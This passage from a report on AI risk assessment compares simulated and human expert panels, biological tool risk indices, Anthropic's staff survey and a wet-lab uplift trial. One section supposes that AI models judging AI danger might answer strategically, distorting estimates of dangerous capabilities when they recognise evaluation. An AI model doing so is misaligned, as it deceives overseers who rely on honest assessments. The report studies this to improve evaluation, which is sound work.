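Some of the Cybench agent descriptions also contained hints about the results. For example, the description of Gemini 1.5 Pro included the phrase "lower success". If the panel saw such a description for the agent whose score was hidden, estimating that score was easier than it looks. But the CyberGym descriptions revealed much less, and the panel's errors there were about as small as on Cybench.

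The panels were much worse at estimating uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals. Using them as 90% ranges in a risk model would make the result look far too certain.

### When a predicted score could replace a test

On CyberGym, the panels' largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panels could see. A developer with a new flagship model is often in this position, but Lorenz and Fritz's method rarely reproduces it. When they hid Claude Opus 4.5's Cybench score of 82%, the panel could still see that its successor had scored 93%. The highest score in their data before Claude Opus 4.5 was 60%. The average errors therefore show how well a panel can fill a gap in a table of results, which is easier than predicting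 the next record.

A larger study, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* by Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), helps to explain what information a prediction needs. They collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and asked GPT-5.5 to predict each hidden score from the scores of five similar models. The median error was 3.5 points with real names and 4.7 points without the names.

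Hiding the names made the predictions here only slightly worse because the prompt still contained information about the target. The researchers had chosen the five comparison models by how closely their results on other benchmarks matched the target's. A panel needs to know something about a system to predict its score, either from its reputation or from its other scores. An unreleased system has no public reputation, so someone has to test it on another benchmark first.

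Once a few scores exist, a language model may be unnecessary. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also built a statistical method, BenchPress, that never sees any names and had a median error of 4.6 points. After putting the scores on a common scale, it predicts each one as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets reflect how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. u₁ and u₂ describe the model's particular strengths, and v₁ and v₂ describe how much the benchmark depends on them. These few numbers are enough because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. In groups of models all tested on the same benchmarks, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

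The researchers also tried BenchPress on 27 newly released models, using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures count each revealed score as an error of zero, so the improvement on the scores that were still unknown was smaller. The median also doesn't show the size of the worst errors, which matter most for noticing a dangerous system. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any earlier one.

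Scores on a new benchmark are harder still to predict, because no system has a score on it yet. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 only written descriptions of tests and asked it to predict how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. Across 2,290 published results its average error was about 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the overall average. Seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points on a small sample, on which GPT-5 did better.

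A developer could therefore reasonably use predicted scores to decide which tests to run first, or to skip a routine benchmark on a minor update of a well-tested model. Predictions are a poor substitute for testing a model likely to set a record, or for running a new test of misuse potential that has not been run on any similar model.

### Comparisons with human panels

Most quantities in a risk model have no published answer, so Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. In SaferAI's pilot on malware, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of group A, the more worried group, by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. GPT-5.1's estimates must therefore have differed from group B's by at least 11.6 points on average. Since the experts themselves disagreed, GPT-5.1's closeness to group A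 is little evidence that group A was right.

The largest gap between the models and both human groups came on a puzzle that took the fastest team just over two hours. The human experts noticed that it was slow to solve rather than technically hard, and put the chance of a successful attack at 30% to 39%. The models' estimates were 51% to 61%, possibly because they treated the long solution time as a sign of difficulty.

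On the ransomware panel, the models were close to the humans on probabilities but not on quantities. The scenario started with 10 criminal groups. With an AI system that could solve the hardest benchmark task, the human median was 30 groups, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. Both models' written reasons included limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but the models set those limits at very different levels, so an analyst couldn't tell from the reasons which number to use.

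One disagreement between the human experts and the models came from the wording of a question. The organisers' worksheet listed 30% as the share of victims who pay a ransom and $550,000 as the average payment among those who do, but the question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model started from 30% of that, or $165,000, which was a defensible reading of the question. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they meant the average among victims who pay, all the personas started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

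Before the correction, the summary step had made the problem worse with Claude Opus 4.1. The only persona that interpreted the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed that the others were far lower. In the Great Barrier Reef study, discussion corrected one person's misreading, but most of this panel had misread the question, and the exchange spread the error. Claude Opus 4.1's written reasons didn't mention the 30% calculation. Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the model's reasoning traces, the working it produces before its answer, so an organiser who wants to audit a simulated panel should keep those too.

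The third comparison was with a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 with high warming, both simulated panels had a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's figure was still about half the human one, while Claude Opus 4.1's was close to it.

Lorenz and Fritz then gave measurements made after 2018 to GPT-5.1, and its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that an organiser can easily update a simulated panel, but not that the new estimates are better. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

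### SaferAI's simulated experts

Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas. For each benchmark task, the model had to work out what solving it involves, make a first estimate, consider what its uncertainty range would imply, and then give a final answer. They used a single round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

In the ransomware scenario, where the two panels could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 70% lower, the total is 37 times lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

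Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, especially as the human experts disagreed most about quantities too. But some of the simulated answers were inconsistent. The prompt stated that the imaginary AI system could solve a given task and all easier ones, so a harder task should never mean less help for attackers. For some factors, the simulated experts still gave a lower estimate for a harder task. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack, or that its judgment of difficulty may even have been more accurate than their ranking. The humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers.

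This comparison covers one scenario and one model. It doesn't justify raising the estimates for the other eight scenarios by a fixed amount, because the direction of the error could change with the model. On the same ransomware questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates of the number of attackers than the human panel did.

### Memory, false agreement and circularity

A language model might predict a benchmark score well because it saw the score during training. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by asking for each agent's Cybench score without showing any other results. GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4, about three to four times their errors in the main experiment. When the researchers counted only results published after each model's training data ended, the errors in the main experiment rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Park and colleagues similarly found that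 GPT-5 was about as accurate on results published after its training data ended as on older ones. Remembering the scores therefore explains little of the models' accuracy, although they clearly used what they had learned about other systems.

False agreement is a more serious problem, because five personas on one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An organiser who looked only at one model's final answers would see a near-consensus, even though another model's answers differed.

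Such a consensus may be worth little. By the formula for shared errors, if the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.8, five personas would be worth only 1.2 independent experts, and a hundred would be worth less than 1.3. Changing the personas makes little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five identical superforecasters, the average estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the disagreement between different models. This could still miss errors that several models learned from the same public sources.

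The last objection is that AI systems would be judging the danger of AI systems. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the simulated expert and the model whose Cybench score defined the current state of the art. It was in effect estimating how much harm criminals could do with a system as capable as itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates may become more biased, or even strategic, as models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating AI.

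The existing comparisons show no sign that models generally play down the danger. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher risk estimates than the humans in both cyber studies. But accurate predictions of harmless benchmark scores can't rule out strategic answers, since a model could answer those questions honestly and distort only its answers about dangerous capabilities. Using models from several developers would make a distortion by one of them easier to notice, as long as the others didn't share it.

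Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust simulated experts even when they are as accurate as human ones, and favour combining simulated experts with human oversight. SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to review all the simulated estimates for implausible values. But that reviewer, like Righetti's, saw the estimates first and may have anchored on them. A stronger check would be to have human experts answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the model's answers.

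## Rating AI systems without running them

A panel's prediction of a test score can later be checked against the result. Organisations also use a looser kind of expert judgement, in which specialists study documents about a system, or recall their own experience with it, and assign it a category such as "high concern". Research institutes rate biological tools this way because there are too many to test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has relied on its employees' opinions because a new model did too well on the tests meant to rule out a dangerous capability.

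### The argument for reading instead of testing

Biological tools are AI programs for specialised scientific work, such as designing proteins or predicting the effects of a mutation. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe them as narrow but highly capable. Most public debate has been about chatbots, but Halstead warns in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological tools may pose greater risks and will probably need a different policy.

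In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, proposed that governments assess biological AI tools mainly from the scientific literature and conversations with experts. The British government was already testing the most advanced general-purpose models, and leading companies had agreed to give it access before release. Smith and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, doubted that this arrangement would work for biological tools.

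One obstacle to testing biological AI tools directly is their variety. Most chatbots take text and return text, so evaluators can put the same questions to all of them. Biological tools differ from one another in their inputs and outputs, so a test of whether one can design a harmful protein is useless for another that assembles genomes. Evaluators also need different specialist skills to run each tool properly.

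Testing only the riskiest tools would save work, but someone would first have to identify them. With general-purpose models, a government can start with a few large companies or with the models that took the most computing power to train. Neither shortcut works well for biological tools, because the leading ones come from many universities and firms, and some take little computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 3 × 10²¹ calculations.

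Researchers also don't know which steps in developing a biological weapon hold attackers back most. A tool that saves laboratory work might matter most to a group with little money, while a tool for designing new biological agents might matter more to a state. Smith and colleagues argue that a cheap assessment avoids these problems because it can cover a wide range of tools, so nobody has to choose a few beforehand. It also avoids the risk that a test will spread harmful knowledge.

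Smith and colleagues accept that a category of tools may need direct tests if it looks high-risk and the literature and experts can't settle how dangerous it is. Red-teamers would probe the tools first. Evaluators could then turn any harmful capability the red-teamers found into a repeatable automated test for later tools, and the red-teamers could look more closely at any tool with a worrying result. But where documents and experts give enough information for a decision, Smith and colleagues think testing is unlikely to be worth the extra cost and hazard.

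The proposal's weakness is that if nobody understands the threats well enough to choose tools for testing, the experts who rate the tools don't understand them well enough either. Smith and colleagues reply that doing the assessments will improve that understanding, which is plausible only if the literature contains the relevant facts. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies of AI and biological risk were few, often speculative and limited in their methods. Those studies suggested that the tools of the time posed no immediate risk, but the evidence is too thin to support much confidence either way.

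A literature review also depends on other people's tests. Developers usually publish how well a tool does the job they built it for. If a vaccine designer reports that a tool predicts mutations accurately, an expert can infer that it might help with misuse. If nobody has tried the tool on a task related to misuse, the expert has to guess from its design.

### The Global Risk Index

CLTR and RAND Europe used this approach in the Global Risk Index, published in September 2025. According to *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), the team defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. Of these, 367 seemed to have potential frontier capabilities, and the team chose 57 for individual assessment.

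The assessment covered what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get hold of it. The team combined these into a single score, which determined the recommendation.

| Result | Number of tools | Share of the 57 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Take action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

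The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that eight of the 13 tools in the highest group (61.5%) were fully open source. Anyone can copy such a tool, and its developer can't recall it. The report also cites a study that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

Red means that a tool deserves attention because of what it can do and who can get it. The colours don't measure how likely someone is to use a tool in an attack, though they are easy to misread as measurements of risk. An analyst would need further estimates from experts to use them in a model like Righetti's.

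The team picked the 57 tools it scored to cover a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities, not as a random sample. The other 1,074 tools have no score of their own, including 310 that the team had thought might be at the frontier. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 23% to the whole list and conclude that about 260 tools deserve a red rating, or to treat the unscored tools as safe.

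The scores also depend on who gives them. Two specialists might agree about what a tool does but disagree about how much that would help an attacker. The usual check is to have them rate the same tools separately and count how often they agree. Zakaria gives no such figure, and even a fairly high one could be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose two people assigned the three results at random, in the proportions the index found. They would still agree on

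0.51² + 0.26² + 0.23² ≈ 38%

of the tools. If two real raters agreed on 70%, they would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed, probably to avoid giving attackers a list of useful tools. They wanted to study how governments regulate protein engineering tools, the category with the most red ratings, and had to build a substitute list from a public database. Their list left out some influential tools because the database classified them as general-purpose or didn't include them. Withholding the names is a reasonable precaution, but it means that readers have to trust the raters.

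In a related RAND project, *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) had experts rate how mature eight technologies were and how mature they would soon become. They then used the ratings to assess how each technology could make it easier for non-state groups to develop biological agents. They present their method as transparent and repeatable, but call for a broader variety of experts. Ratings of whole technologies don't reveal which tools are dangerous, so they are safer to publish but less useful for deciding which tools to restrict.

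### Ratings that go out of date

Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research, so a one-off index soon misses many important tools. RAND is now building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to keep the ratings current. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes plans for automated web searches to find new tools and a specialised language model to read their technical descriptions and pick out the tools that experts should review. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would see detailed assessments.

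The observatory will also include a calculator that estimates a tool's risk and suggests safeguards after developers enter the tool's characteristics and their release plans. RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate. A developer who wants to release a tool has a reason to describe it favourably, and both the calculator and the language model will rely only on the description.

Even an accurate description of a tool may not be enough, because the danger can depend on what people connect to it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also sorts biological AI into risk tiers, and it treats a capability's tier as dependent on context rather than fixed. The tiers account for how accessible a capability is and how serious the consequences could be. The paper places AI agents that carry out laboratory work in the high tier because of their autonomy, regardless of how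 sophisticated any single output is.

The difficulty of using biological tools once limited who could misuse them. A user might have to choose the right program, prepare data, write scripts and interpret technical results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents can do some of this work. An agent might also combine several tools that look fairly harmless when experts rate them separately, or rebuild a restricted tool from published papers.

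Some of these abilities are already testable. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI agents could select suitable biological tools for a set of tasks, and studied how the agents used two particular tools. The agents managed the initial steps, which could make the tools accessible to people with less expertise. This doesn't show that the agents could complete a dangerous design, and Lee and colleagues call for targeted tests of that. But it is a reason to revise any rating that assumed a tool was hard to use, even if the tool hasn't changed.

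Alongside the index, Zakaria recommends urgently testing the priority tools directly, with evaluations and red teaming, and regularly reassessing the whole field. The index helps decide where to focus that effort, much as CLTR proposed in 2024.

### What a screen saves and what it misses

An invented example shows what a government would gain and lose by letting experts choose which tools to test. Suppose there are 1,000 tools, of which 20 are dangerous. Working from documents, the experts flag 80% of the dangerous tools and 10% of the others, so the number they flag is

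0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 980 = 16 + 98 = 114

Evaluators then test 114 tools instead of 1,000. If the tests are always right, the evaluators find 16 of the 20 dangerous tools. The other four go untested because the experts cleared them.

Only 14% of the flagged tools are dangerous, so a flag is a good reason to test a tool but a poor reason to ban it. About 0.45% of the 886 tools that the experts cleared are dangerous, compared with 2% of all the tools, so a cleared tool is less likely to be dangerous but hasn't been shown to be safe.

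It takes about seven tests to find each dangerous tool in the flagged group. Finding the four dangerous tools among those cleared would take 886 more tests, or about 222 for each one. At $50,000 a test, that is about $11 million per dangerous tool. A government might be willing to pay this if a missed tool could contribute to a pandemic, but some of the additional tests could themselves be hazardous.

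The experts could also flag tools more readily. The table compares three invented panels.

| Dangerous tools flagged | Other tools flagged | Tools to test | Dangerous tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 61 | 8 |
| 80% | 10% | 114 | 4 |
| 95% | 40% | 411 | 1 |

Moving from the second panel to the third takes 297 extra tests and finds three more dangerous tools, or one for every 99 tests. The best choice depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous tool. An organiser should decide this before asking experts to sort tools into "test" and "don't test". Otherwise each expert will make that judgment without stating it, and their judgments will differ.

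A second panel may not catch what the first one missed. If its errors were independent of the first panel's, it would on average flag 80% of the four remaining tools and leave fewer than one. But if the first panel missed them because their developers had never published anything about the relevant capability, the second panel would read the same papers and probably miss all four. New and unusual tools are especially likely to be missed for this reason, and they are also the tools we would learn the most from testing.

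Nobody knows what share of dangerous tools the raters flagged in the real index. Testing only the tools rated red could reveal false alarms but not misses. To estimate the misses, evaluators would have to test some of the tools that received no warning.

### Staff surveys at Anthropic

Company staff have usually used the system themselves, which gives them an advantage over people who rate tools from documents, but they also have a stake in the rating.

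Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter protections once a model crosses certain capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This threshold concerns automated AI research rather than misuse, but it is a clear case of expert opinion replacing a test. Anthropic had planned to rule the ability out by showing that a model scored below set levels on simpler tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels, so the scores could no longer rule it out. They also couldn't show that the model had crossed the threshold, because a researcher's job requires much longer and less tidy work than the tasks did.

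Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests before release, therefore bases this judgement mainly on impressions of the model's work and on a survey of 16 employees. According to the card, none of them believed the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future tools around it. Anthropic had also included staff surveys in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, but the survey became one of the main reasons for the conclusion with Opus 4.6.

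METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, obtained the survey questions when it reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on the same survey. The most important question concerned the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Because someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, sixteen such answers can't show that the chance is small.

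The first round of answers was also less reassuring than the final result, with five of the 16 employees choosing a higher answer. Anthropic messaged the five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more sceptical of the model on reflection. Four then said that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, although Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR considered it inaccurate to say that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

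Following up on odd answers can correct misreadings, as it did in the Great Barrier Reef study. But an IDEA discussion includes the whole panel, while Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more danger. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that made their answers imply less danger, nobody would have noticed. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel less free to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

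The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision about the model's safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, so an employee who did expect to see them had to contradict the form.

All the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and a higher safety level would have meant more work and possibly delay. This doesn't mean they answered dishonestly. They knew the job and the model better than most outsiders, and some may have been more worried than the public. But an outside panel wouldn't have had the same conflict of interest. Anthropic has an internal team that criticises its capability assessments, and it consults external experts, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make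 the final decision.

The small sample matters less than these problems. If the 15 people who eventually gave a direct answer were a random sample of staff, up to 18% of all staff could have disagreed with them, and a sample that size would still include no dissenters one time in 20. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most employees shared. METR doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, partly because of its earlier trial with software developers. It is especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools when respondents have spent little time with the model.

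The question also covered only part of the risk. An AI system that carried out every experiment while humans chose the research direction would not fully replace a researcher, but it could still speed up AI development enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted evidence, such as uplift trials in several fields. Without such evidence, a survey of AI researchers provides little information about the risks in biology or cyberattacks.

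Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this view largely on evidence outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model. The model had also been in public use for months, and no one had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The survey's conclusion may well have been right, but it took direct tests and experience with the model to make it convincing.

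METR recommends letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "below 1%". It also recommends using neutral wording, surveying more people, and reporting how long each had used the model. These changes would bring the survey closer to a proper elicitation. METR's own review also had a conflict of interest, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not veto it or remove anything, and METR hopes to limit the company to redacting sensitive information in future.

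In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the decision to release the model under existing protections but concluded that the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic calls such assessments difficult and subjective, and now depends on them less. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and to make each report meet the standard for models above the threshold. For this requirement, the company no longer has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. This approach works when a precaution is easy enough to take in either case, but it would be harder to apply to a precaution such as delaying a release.

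A company can also compare a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded from a set of evaluations that the model didn't extend the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is easier than judging from scratch how dangerous a model is. But if the company underestimated the stronger model's danger, it will underestimate the weaker one's too.

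Anthropic relied less on a survey for biological misuse. The Opus 4.6 card includes uplift trials, expert red teaming and automated tests in biology. But it says that the next biological threshold is also becoming harder to rule out, and that evaluations in general may have to depend more on expert judgement.

### What European rules accept

The EU's code of practice requires direct tests as well as expert opinion, so a developer could not use a staff survey as its only evidence about a model the code covers. A survey could still help the developer interpret the tests or notice something they failed to detect.

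A developer that has run the tests can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a tool for displaying evidence relevant to the code. For this reason, its grades exclude benchmarks that measure how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. If these counted towards the cyber risk grade, a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe. Readers can also read too much into a grade. In a survey of the dashboard's users, 20 agreed that they understood what the score represented, but only 12 agreed that the dashboard made clear that one overall score can't show that a company is safe.

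The code applies to general-purpose AI, so it is unclear whether it covers biological tools. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU's rules should cover at least one, the protein model ESM3. It links the model's documented capabilities to steps in developing a biological weapon. If regulators accepted this argument, a rating based on documents would have led to a legal duty to test. The code imposes no such duty for tools outside the rules, and an expert's reading of the literature may be their only assessment.

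## Expert forecasts compared with measured results

Several groups of experts have predicted the results of AI tests in advance. Comparing their forecasts with the results shows how misleading it would have been to rely on a panel instead of the test. The case most relevant to misuse is a laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Other forecasts cover benchmark scores, software development and the spread of AI.

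### A laboratory trial and 77 forecasts

Active Site tested whether language models help novices with the laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

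Participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used a model.

The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that five of the 76 people without LLMs (6.6%) and four of the 77 with LLMs (5.2%) succeeded.

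Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of a 12% success rate without models and 27% with them. The table also gives the forecasts of two of the groups and the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many participants they needed.

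| | Without models | With models | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The gains and ratios for the forecasters compare two medians, so they only roughly reflect what any one person expected.

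Sampling error could explain why the group without models scored below the forecast. Five successes among 76 people give an exact 95% interval of 2.2% to 14.7% for the true success rate, which includes the forecast of 12%. If the true rate had been 12%, a group of this size would have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

The forecast error for the group with models is far too large to be explained by chance. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 12.8% for the true success rate. If the true rate were 27%, about 21 people would be expected to succeed, and the probability of four or fewer successes would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that probability would be only about 0.4%.

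The trial is less informative about relative uplift because it recorded only nine successes in total. The median forecasts imply that models would somewhat more than double the success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The difference in success rates has an approximate 95% interval from 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher, which excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecasts imply.

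Roughly 12 points of the forecasters' 22-point error came from overrating novices in general, and the other 10 came from overrating the models. If they had known that 6.6% of novices would succeed without models, and had still expected models to multiply that rate by 2.25, they would have predicted about 15% instead of 27%.

The designers were further off than the median forecaster, although they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. They also misjudged which tasks were hard. They expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn that skill from a mentor, but 55% of the participants without AI models managed it. The low overall success rate came from the other two tasks.

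The models did seem to help somewhat. With them, 69% of participants completed the cell task, and those who completed it did so sooner and in fewer attempts than those without models. The researchers split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling all five tasks in the trial, the researchers estimated that models would raise success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The interval is consistent with the modest benefit implied by the virologists' two forecasts, but also with no benefit.

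### Which group predicted best?

The superforecasters came closest on absolute success rates. Their forecast for the people without models amounts to about six successes, compared with the actual five, while the virologists' forecast amounts to 23. The biosecurity experts' medians were in between.

The evidence for this ranking is weak. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's, either for the group with models (p = 0.065) or for the group without (p = 0.179). The differences between the superforecasters and all the experts were even less clear, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. Parry and colleagues call the order robust because the three groups kept it in more than 75% of many random resamples of the forecasters, but the order changed in up to a quarter of them. In their conclusions, they are more careful and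 decline to draw firm lessons from a single noisy result.

A broader measure of accuracy favours the superforecasters somewhat more. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards ranges for being narrow and correct. The best 15 people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If group made no difference, the expected split would be about six superforecasters, six biosecurity experts and three virologists. But the 12 answers probably aren't independent, because someone who expected novices to do badly could have scored well on most of them from that one belief.

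The ranking also depends on what an organiser wants to know. The virologists were the furthest off on how many novices would succeed, but the ratio between their forecasts with and without AI, 1.3, was the lowest and the closest to the pooled estimate. They mainly misjudged how people would do without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they were beginners, though the survey can't confirm this. Their error on success rates isn't a reason to exclude virologists from a panel that estimates uplift as a ratio.

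### How the result changed estimates of risk

The same 77 people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate among the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

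The experts changed their forecasts only slightly, even though the result surprised most of them. A small change is reasonable because success in the laboratory is only one factor in the risk, and the trial used models from 2025 while the question was about 2028. Some of the 0.3% also came from accidents unrelated to language models.

Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If 50% succeeded with models, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters therefore thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk. In Righetti's model, the risk also rises by a smaller factor than the number of capable people does.

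The actual revision looks slightly too small compared with these answers. The median forecaster had expected 27%, and the measured result was 5%. In the imagined trial, a gap of about that size more than doubled the estimated risk, but the real result lowered the median estimate by only a third. The comparison is rough, because a result from 2026 would be better evidence about 2028 than one from 2025.

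The forecasters' risk estimates were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the forecasters seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. As with any Delphi exercise, the agreement doesn't show that the new estimates are more accurate, and they have not yet been checked against any outcome.

Forecasters' accuracy in predicting the trial was also only weakly related to their estimates of the risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters had a median estimate of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. They were less worried than the whole panel, but the difference was tiny compared with the 200-fold range of opinion. Giving these 15 people more weight would slightly lower the overall risk estimate, but there would be little reason to trust it more.

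The panel may now be relying too heavily on one trial. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. The trial can't distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 12%, so the forecasters agree more closely than the evidence warrants. The improvement they expect is also slow, given that Rodriguez and colleagues found models were giving novices better advice within about a year.

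### The virology threshold

Experts have made the opposite error about benchmark scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey on epidemics, most respondents expected AI to match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The respondents were well qualified, with 78% holding a doctorate and 59% reporting expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

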